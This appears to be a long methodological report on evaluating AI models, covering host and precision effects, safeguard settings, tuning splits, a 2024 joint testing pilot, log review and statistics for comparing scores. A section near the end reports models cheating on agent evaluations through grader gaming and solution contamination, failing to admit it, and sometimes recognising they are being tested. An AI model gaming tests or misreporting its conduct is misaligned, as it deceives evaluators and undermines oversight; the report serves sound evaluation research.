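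Published charts can mix results obtained with and without tools. In one set of results, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% on the 2025 AIME with tools and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond without them. The gap does not by itself show that the model is better at mathematics than at science, because the two tests differed in tool access as well as subject.

Turning tools on can also require turning reasoning off. UK AISI's *Model Providers* notes that GPT-6 Luna has this restriction on the older of OpenAI's two interfaces. Inspect uses the newer interface by default, but if a tester switched to the older one to compare runs with and without tools, only the run without tools could use reasoning.

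### Hosts and numerical precision

The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times with each of several hosts, requesting high reasoning effort each time. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports a median score of 93.3% for most hosts, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for a heavily compressed version called CompactifAI.

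Azure's problem was old software that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Once Microsoft fixed it, Azure also scored 93.3%, so the difference between medium and high effort was about 13 points. Epoch AI found a similar fault when it used Amazon's service through OpenRouter, where gpt-oss scored the same at all three effort levels because the setting never reached the model. Testers can easily catch this by running a few questions at low and high effort and comparing the token counts.

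A host can compress a model by storing its numerical weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and time. This is called quantisation. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of every token. Over a long chain of reasoning, one changed token can alter the steps that follow, so a short factual test may miss damage that a reasoning test reveals.

Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares hosts with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored at most half as high as the reference. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same setting, while most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Artificial Analysis chose questions that separate good hosts from bad ones, so the gaps would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark.

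When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model itself on rented processors instead of using an outside host, and it used the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to rule out a configuration error. A small evaluator may not be able to afford this, and nobody outside the company can do it with a closed model.

### Safeguards on or off

A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. GPQA Diamond includes chemistry and biology questions, and a cautious model might refuse to answer a few of them. Five refusals would lower its score by about 2.5 points if it would otherwise have answered all five correctly.

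Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer would get, while turning them off brings the score closer to the model's underlying ability, which an institute needs to know if somebody might get round the safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI says its testers need to be able to turn safeguards off and on. An evaluator without that access can reword prompts to reduce refusals, or count the refusals in the logs and report them separately. The International Network asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempt to bypass them.

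### Tuning without spoiling the test

A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score will usually report too high a figure. If 20 prompts each had a true accuracy of 80% on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, and chance affected each run independently, the best of the 20 would score about 85%. Because all the runs use the same questions, the real overestimate would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

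UK AISI's protocol guards against this by separating the data used for tuning from the data used for the final score. The International Network's guide, which draws on it, describes three sets with no items in common:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, which testers use to try things by hand and read the replies.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts, effort levels and other settings.
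- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they leave alone until they have fixed the protocol and then use for the reported score.

UK AISI's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. How hard they should try to get the best performance from a model depends partly on who they worry might misuse it. A lone amateur may do little more than ask the model a plain question, while a well-funded group could build tools around it and run it many times.

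If faults turn up in the final run, METR (2024) lets testers fix "spurious" failures but not "real" ones, which they may work on only during tuning. A mistake in organic chemistry would be a real failure, while a reply that the host cut off could reasonably be called spurious, since a determined user could find another host.

The split makes the reported score less precise on a small benchmark. If the institute sets aside four of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions for exploration and 146 for tuning, it has 48 left for the reported score. Each is then worth 2.1 points instead of half a point. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 5.8. The seven questions with disputed answer keys could also distort the score more. On average, one or two of them would land in the evaluation set, but if four did, they could lower a model's score by eight points.

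The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. The institute could tune on 50 questions and keep 144 for testing, which would reduce the standard error to 3.3 points. Fifty questions are enough to show that a host is cutting replies short, but too few to show that one prompt is three points better than another. This split is probably better for a reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, where prompt wording seems to matter little.

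Another option is to tune on the 250 GPQA questions outside Diamond and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final score. The 250 are less reliable, because they include some that the expert checkers got wrong, and a prompt that suits them may not be the best one for Diamond. The institute's staff would also have to avoid changing the prompt between models in response to Diamond scores, because that would be tuning on the evaluation set.

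## Reproducing a score and checking the run

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and got different scores. They were trying out joint testing before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members wanted to learn how to run a test together, so they accepted that GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was probably saturated.

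### The 2024 pilot

The teams met every week, kept notes on settings such as temperature and reply length, and used two harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot. On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Singaporean team still got only 89.9%, and the highest and lowest of the three scores were more than five points apart.

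To find out why, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each team's code extracted the final answer from a reply and in how many tokens the model could write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
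| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

A rise of 6.3 points on 1,319 problems means that about 83 more answers from the same model were counted as correct. In its account, the Network doesn't say how many of these the scorer had misread and how many the token limit had cut short. It also doesn't say whether the remaining 1.6-point difference between Britain and the United States is more than chance.

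SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer in the text, to check whether a model will make one up. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong in the answer, with recall, the share of the answer's words that the model gave. If the answer is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Small changes in wording can therefore change the score even when the model's answer is correct.

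The American team scored more than nine points above the British one after spending extra time on its prompt. The gap was not caused by a bug that could be fixed, so the members chose to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which is more informative about the model than any one of the three scores.

Only the American team ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompt used English reasoning whatever the language of the question, which may have lowered the model's scores in other languages. The members suggested writing examples in each language with help from native speakers.

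### What a common harness would have prevented

The fault came to light because the three institutes had done the work separately. If they had all run one harness's GSM8K task unchanged, they would have had the same scorer and default token limit, and the gap would probably never have appeared. But a shared set-up can also hide a shared fault. If all three had used Singapore's original set-up, they might have agreed on about 90%.

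A common harness wouldn't have made the SQuAD scores agree, because each of the three teams chose its prompt deliberately and could have used that prompt in Inspect too. The Network also lists causes outside the harness, including the model version, the hardware and the numerical precision at which a host runs the model.

The members discussed pre-registration, which means agreeing on a test's methods and writing them down before running it. This would have revealed the differences in the SQuAD prompts at the start. It would have helped less with the bug in the answer extraction, because bugs are unintended and don't usually appear in a written plan.

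The Network's later exercises offered fewer chances to catch such a fault. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore ran the main fraud and data-leakage tests on Moonshot, and members analysed the results in their own languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Dividing the work this way saves effort, but when only one institute runs the model, there is no second score that could reveal an error.

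### Rerunning, rebuilding and reaching the same conclusion

People who say they have reproduced a score may mean that they reran the original code with the original settings, which shows whether the result is stable. They may mean that they wrote new code from the test's description, which shows whether the result depends on one team's code. Or they may mean that they used different prompts, items or methods and reached the same conclusion about the model.

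Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. A rerun of Singapore's first GSM8K test would have repeated the mistake. Two teams whose scores differ by three points may still reach the same decision. If an institute sends every model that scores above 80% on GPQA Diamond to its specialists, it would send the model whether it scored 86% or 89%. But a developer that disputes the institute's score would want the exact rerun.

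### What still varies at temperature zero

Rerunning the same code at temperature 0 often produces different text, even though the model always picks its most likely token. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

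Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests in a batch. This changes the results only slightly, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies differed from that word on.

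Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. With the 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups, equivalent to nearly three of the exam's 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. A model of similar size that doesn't reason at length varied by only 1.7 points on the AIME, presumably because a short reply has fewer places to diverge.

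The variation on the AIME disappeared with a 32-bit format. That format needs more memory, so Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores a model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab showing that a GPU can give identical results every time for an identical batch. But a provider batches each request with other customers' requests, and the batch size depends on traffic, which a tester using a closed model through its developer's servers can't control. Testers who host an open-weight model themselves have more choice. Thinking Machines Lab has shown how to make the calculation independent of the batch, though it then runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem.

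Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in sampling, doesn't help with any of this, since no sampling takes place at temperature 0. Other things can change between runs too:

- The provider may update or compress the model behind an unchanged name. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a platform for comparing models, also found that it couldn't verify whether a closed service adds routing, tools or other processing to the model's own reply.
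- A judge model may grade the same answer differently, for the same reasons that the tested model may write it differently.
- Tools may return different results. Some of the agent tests in the Network's third exercise originally used a language model to imitate tools, and the organisers wrote fixed replacements by hand so that every run would get the same output.

### How far small mathematics tests move

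Most testers of reasoning models use a temperature above 0 and accept some randomness. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this randomness in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by running nine small models 20 times each with different seeds. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 on 40 problems from the AMC, another American competition.

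They call this a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can't be right. If each problem's outcome is independent, a score on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and no model in their main results exceeds 8.9 on that AIME exam. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. A gap that large still makes a single AIME run nearly worthless for comparing similar models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of six points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.9.

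Their work also covers each sense of reproducing a score. They reran the same code on five computing clusters, and one model's average score on the 2024 AIME differed by up to eight points between clusters, while another's differed by up to six. Part of this difference is chance, because five averages of ten runs each would typically span about four points for models this variable, even on identical machines. The hardware probably made a difference too, but one smaller than eight points.

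They then kept the model, hardware and settings fixed and changed the harness. One model scored 26.6% in both harnesses, and another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. With only three runs per model, that gap could also be due to chance.

The conclusions were the least reproducible. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10–15% from a further round of reinforcement learning. In ten runs each on the 2024 AIME, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, while the model they started from averaged 28.7%. Most similar claims also failed to replicate, but one model, DeepScaleR, improved clearly, to 37.0%.

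In newer work, results still vary by host. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120b and finds a range of 9.5 points on the 2025 AIME. Chance alone would produce some spread among 19 scores on a 30-problem exam, but earlier tests traced one such gap to a faulty setting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts offer different maximum context lengths for the same model, so some could cut off long reasoning.

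Scores vary less between runs on larger tests. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, most of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested had a standard deviation below two points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so an institute that runs it should expect a standard deviation higher than on MATH500 but lower than on smaller tests, and can measure it by running the test several times.

### A small run first

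The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to start with a small part of the test, fix what goes wrong, and alternate between small and larger runs until they trust the set-up. For GPQA Diamond, a tester might run ten questions and check that every reply is complete, that the scorer extracted the answer letter correctly, and that raising the reasoning effort raises the token count.

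Ten questions will reveal a fault that affects most replies, but they may miss a rarer one. If a fault affects a share *f* of items, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* random items is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A fault like the one in the pilot, which affected about 6% of items, would appear in ten items 46% of the time and in 50 items 95% of the time. Someone also has to read the replies, because a correct answer that the scorer misread otherwise looks the same as a wrong one.

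The next check is to compare the score with a published one. Singapore's 89.9% would have looked reasonable if no one else had run the test. The comparison is only useful if the settings were similar, as the three SQuAD scores show.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers have to read what the model wrote whether or not the score matches, because a matching score can still come from a faulty run, and the score alone doesn't show why a mismatch occurred. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff from UK AISI and CAISI, sets out a procedure: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build an automated scanner, validate it and use the results.

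Nobody can read every transcript of a large run, so Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a random sample, along with runs that ended near a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, and cases where a model solved hard items but failed easy ones. On GPQA Diamond, a tester could also read the transcripts for questions that a strong model got right in some runs and wrong in others.

Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. The model attempted each of 40 challenges ten times. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model had sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway, so the low scores partly reflected what it was willing to do.

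To count these cases, they first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed many refusals because models phrase them in different ways. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four classes: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and a complete refusal. In early trials, this model sometimes tried to continue the hacking challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions.

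### Checking the scanner

A scanner is also a model and can make mistakes, so testers compare its labels with people's. Dubois and colleagues did this on 400 transcripts. The scanner's F1 score for separating refusals from non-refusals was 0.998. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contained a refusal, and recall, the share of refusals that the scanner flagged. The scanner chose the correct class out of four 99% of the time.

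Those figures are excellent, but the behaviour is fairly clear-cut and they were measured against one researcher's labels. It is also unclear which model achieved them, since the paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some models gave up by claiming that a challenge was impossible. They widened the definition of avoidance to include this and rechecked the scanner against the same transcripts. Transcripts not used in the revision would have been a stricter test.

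In the Network's third exercise, annotators could see the judge models' verdicts while making their own. An annotator who is unsure about a case may lean towards the judge's verdict, which would make the judges seem more accurate than they are. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's output from annotators.

How accurate a scanner must be depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 3 transcripts in 1,000 show a problem, and a scanner flags all three along with 1% of the others. About ten of its 13 flags will be false alarms. That is acceptable if a person reads every flagged transcript, but an institute that published the scanner's count would report more than four times the true rate.

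### When the logs change the result

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail isn't enough evidence of what an agent can do. Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to judge whether the scores were right, and checked each task by hand.

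The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The researchers scored 13 models by the share of tasks that each completed in all five attempts. A model with an 80% chance of completing each task on any one attempt would score only 33%. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

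Removing tasks that everyone fails raises the average. From the two figures, the models must have averaged less than 2% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all of the increase comes from leaving them out. The correction is therefore justified only if the tasks were faulty. The manual checks support that, and another research group had independently reported many of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that better benchmarks are the remedy, but doubt that designers can foresee everything an agent will try. They answer the objection that scanners only add another unreliable model by arguing that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. It also costs less than running the agent again. Their argument is strongest for agents, which may take thousands of steps. On GPQA Diamond without tools, each reply is short enough to read and much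 less can go wrong, so a tester can learn a lot by spending an afternoon reading only the wrong answers.

### Refusals, lost marks and degraded models

The most common faults all produce a score of zero, but they call for different responses. If a model refuses a chemistry question, rerunning the question may produce another refusal unless the tester changes the prompt or the safeguards. Open refusals are easy to find, but a model that gives a vague answer or abandons the problem is harder to distinguish from one that can't solve it, which is why Dubois and colleagues put avoidance in a separate category.

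If the scorer failed to credit a correct answer, rescoring the saved replies is enough to correct the result. Such errors can be large even in well-known tests. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and an overly strict scoring rule that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% on another.

If a host serves a degraded version of the model, the tester needs to run the evaluation again. The signs are replies that stop early, unusually low token counts or scores well below those from other hosts. The tester may not be able to confirm the cause, because hosts don't always disclose that they have compressed a model. The simplest test is to run the same items on a second host.

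Testers also have to decide how to count failures. In the Network's third exercise, annotators marked a case "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. The measures defined by Seah and colleagues exclude these cases from the comparison between people and judge models but keep them in the total for the pass rate, so a broken tool could make an agent look less safe. Inspect, by contrast, leaves unreadable grades out of the accuracy calculation. Either rule is defensible if the report gives the number of such cases.

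### Models that score without solving the task

Models can also earn marks by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, and divides it into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task intended. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

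CAISI searched its logs from three agent benchmarks and found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. For most purposes, a difference of a few tenths of a point matters less than the choice of prompt, but a difference of nearly five points could change a ranking.

UK AISI counted attempts to cheat instead, in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Because many attempts fail, this rate doesn't show that the British tests were worse than the American ones. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less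 often than weaker ones, so UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

Asking the model is an unreliable check, because models didn't consistently admit to the attempts and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

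Reading a sample of transcripts will catch frequent cheating but can easily miss rare cases. If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. NIST therefore recommends automated tools alongside human review, and asks evaluators to say how they reviewed their logs. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. It acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

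A reasoning test without tools gives a model few ways to cheat beyond remembering the answer from training. The risk grows when a tester adds web search or lets the model run code. Testers can remove many of the opportunities by setting clear rules in the prompt and blocking internet access unless the task needs it. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently elsewhere.

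### The record a third party needs

Someone who wants to repeat a run needs much more than the name of the benchmark and the score. The International Network asks evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the protocol settings and the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the software. It also wants the full logs of both the tested model and any judge. *JudgeArena* (2026), a harness for tests with judge models, saves the exact command and the value of every setting, including defaults, since a default may change in a later version. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format that also records whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. Together with the hardware details that Yuan and colleagues found to matter, these make up a fairly complete record:

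| What to record | What it lets a third party do |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and dates of the run | Use the same model, or find out that it has changed |
| GPU type and number, batch size and number format, if the tester hosted the model | Repeat the calculation as closely as possible |
| Commit hash, and versions of the test, dataset, harness and other packages | Run the same code on the same items |
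| Full command and all settings, including defaults | Avoid picking up new defaults |
| Prompts, worked examples, tools and state of the safeguards | Give the model the same task |
| Number of items planned, run and scored, and runs per item | Spot an interrupted run or missing marks |
| Every reply and mark, with the judge's prompts and grades | Rescore the answers without running the model |
| Who ran the test, and whether it was a trial, tuning or final run | Judge the tester's interest and avoid citing a trial as a result |

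A harness such as Inspect saves much of this automatically, but researchers often don't publish it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. The 12 papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. None of the 12 fully specified the harness used, mainly because they referred to software packages that can change under the same label. The audit is small and its scoring scheme is new, so the averages are rough.

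Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold logs, such as keeping test items private or protecting a developer's trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. For GPQA Diamond, an institute could publish the settings and marks and share the full replies with other institutes.

Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the test, but a third party with the saved replies can still check the answer key, correct the scorer and recalculate the score.

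Even a perfect record is of limited use to someone who can't run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three of the Network's published joint exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating results to designing tasks, but the published documents show no case of it running a model. To repeat one of these tests, Kenya's institute would need computing power and access to the model as well as the log.

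## Deciding whether two models differ

GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are a small sample of the hard science questions that somebody could have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) adapts methods from other experimental sciences to work out how big the gap between two models' scores must be before it is evidence that the models differ. The maintainers of Inspect Evals use these methods.

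### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average mark is *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error (SE) is the square root of the result:

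SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 90% on 198 questions, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. An average of many independent marks falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 4.2 points, or roughly 86% to 94%. An institute that sends every model above 80% to its specialists can safely send this one. If the threshold were 88%, the institute couldn't be sure whether the model's true score was above it.

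The *p*(1 − *p*) shortcut works only when every mark is 0 or 1. For partial marks, such as the F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0, it tends to overstate the error, so testers should calculate the variance from the marks themselves. Inspect does this by default. Miller points out that Meta used the shortcut throughout its report on Llama 3.

The 1.96 rule also relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. This approximation can be poor for small benchmarks. If a model solves all 30 problems on an AIME test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to solve every such problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5%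 of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from *p*. The choice of formula matters a lot on the AIME, where the Wilson interval for the perfect score runs from 89% to 100%. It matters very little on GPQA Diamond, where the interval for a score of 90% runs from 85.0% to 93.4% and each end moves by less than a point.

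### Two models on the same questions

Say the institute runs two models on GPQA Diamond. Model A gets 182 of the 198 questions right (91.9%) and Model B gets 176 (88.9%), so A leads by 3.0 points.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if the models had taken different exams. The variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.94² + 2.23²) = 2.96 points

A's lead is then 3.0 points plus or minus 5.8. A reader who has only the two published percentages cannot estimate it more precisely.

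The institute also has the marks for each question, so it can use a paired test:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 173 | 9 |
| A wrong | 3 | 13 |

The models got the same mark on 186 questions. Only the other 12 separate them. The difference in marks is +1 on nine questions, −1 on three and 0 on the rest, so its variance is

9/198 + 3/198 − (6/198)² = 0.0597

Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.74 points, so A's lead is 3.0 points plus or minus 3.4. Pairing cuts the margin of error by about two-fifths without extra model calls. It works because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and comparing marks question by question removes the variation caused by that shared difficulty.

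Even so, neither test establishes that A is better. The paired interval runs from B leading by 0.4 points to A leading by 6.4. This interval isn't evidence that the models are equal either, since A could be well ahead.

With so few disagreements, the institute can also use a sign test to calculate the exact probability of such a split arising by chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur 14.6% of the time. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only 3.9% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard. One question going the other way would have changed the verdict, which is a good reason not to treat 5% as a strict cutoff.

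*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have the marks for each item. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. That roughly holds here, with 1.7 points for the difference and 1.9 and 2.2 for the two scores. By this rule, two models that score around 90% on GPQA Diamond need to be about four points apart to count as different. The rule fails for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests, and Wang checked it only on tests where answers are marked right or wrong.

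### The 2024 GSM8K scores again

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported GSM8K scores for Llama 3.1 405B from three institutes, including 94.8% ± 0.6 from the British institute and 96.4% ± 0.5 from the American one. For 1,319 questions, the same formula gives standard errors of 0.61 and 0.51, so the published ± values are evidently single standard errors, and the 95% margins are about twice as wide.

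Singapore's original 89.9% had no reported standard error, but the formula gives one of 0.83 points. The 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States had a standard error of 0.98 points. A gap of nearly seven standard errors is far too large to be explained by sampling error, and the teams did find faults in answer extraction and token limits.

The remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States is borderline. The unpaired margin is also 1.6 points, and the interval excludes zero by a few hundredths of a point. The institutes rounded their scores to one decimal place, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.7 points, which is enough to change whether the interval excludes zero.

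A paired test, which compares the two runs question by question, would probably settle whether their accuracy differs. The British run had about 69 wrong answers and the American run about 48. Both institutes tested the same model, so many of those errors should fall on the same questions. If half of the American errors did, there would be 69 questions that only one run got wrong, and the gap would be 1.6 points plus or minus 1.2. Because the model was the same, a gap like that would come from a difference in set-up, perhaps in the worked examples.

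### How many epochs to run

A model run at a temperature above 0 may get a question right in one epoch and wrong in the next. The variance of its score therefore has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's inconsistency on each question. Averaging the marks over *K* epochs divides the second part by *K* but does not change the first.

It follows that more epochs hardly help once the average run-to-run variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance between questions, which is Miller's condition for stopping. For example, a model might get 168 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right every time, 10 wrong every time and the other 20 right half the time. Its average score would be 89.9%, with an average run-to-run variance of 0.025 and a variance between questions of 0.066.

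| Epochs | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.2 points |
| 4 | ± 3.7 points |
| 10 | ± 3.6 points |
| No limit | ± 3.6 points |

Four epochs are plenty here, and the institute would do better to spend the money on more questions. Extra epochs reduce the variance more when a model answers less consistently. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, four epochs halve the variance.

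Testers don't know these variances in advance, so Abbas and colleagues estimate them by running 100 random questions for ten epochs. With fewer epochs, the question averages still contain a lot of run-to-run noise, which makes the questions look more varied than they are. Wang found that estimates for paired comparisons on MATH500 could be off by about 70% with five answers per question, unless the tester corrected for this noise.

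A more serious mistake is to count every answer as a separate question. Ten epochs of GPQA Diamond produce 1,980 answers, and putting 1,980 into the formula gives a margin of 1.3 points instead of 3.6. Inspect's default averaging avoids this.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to get rid of the noise, although this would take less compute. Suppose a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it always succeeds on questions where its chance was above a half and always fails where it was below. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one epoch stays the same, but extra epochs can no longer reduce it.

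Epochs help most when the tester also uses a paired test. Pairing removes much of the variance between questions, so what remains is mostly run-to-run noise, which averaging over epochs can reduce. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models must reach about 11 points to be significant with one run of each model and an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about eight points, and using both lowers it to between two and four.

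Averaging can also mislead, because with enough epochs almost any consistent gap becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of getting each true-or-false question right and another has a 61% chance. With enough epochs, an evaluator could show that the second is better. But if each model answered each question many times and took a majority vote, both would get every question right.

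### How many questions a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to use power analysis to choose the number of items where they can, though it gives no formula. Miller does. To detect a true gap of *δ* 80% of the time at the 5% standard, a paired test needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²

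questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference in marks on a question. In the invented comparison, *V* is 0.0597. If A's true lead is 3.0 points, the institute needs about 510 similar questions. The whole of GPQA has only 448. With the 198 in Diamond, the test would detect the lead only about four times in ten, and the smallest gap it would detect 80% of the time is 4.9 points.

An institute can do this calculation before it spends anything, using *V* from earlier models. GPQA Diamond with one epoch is the wrong test for distinguishing models two points apart, because it will mostly produce statistical ties.

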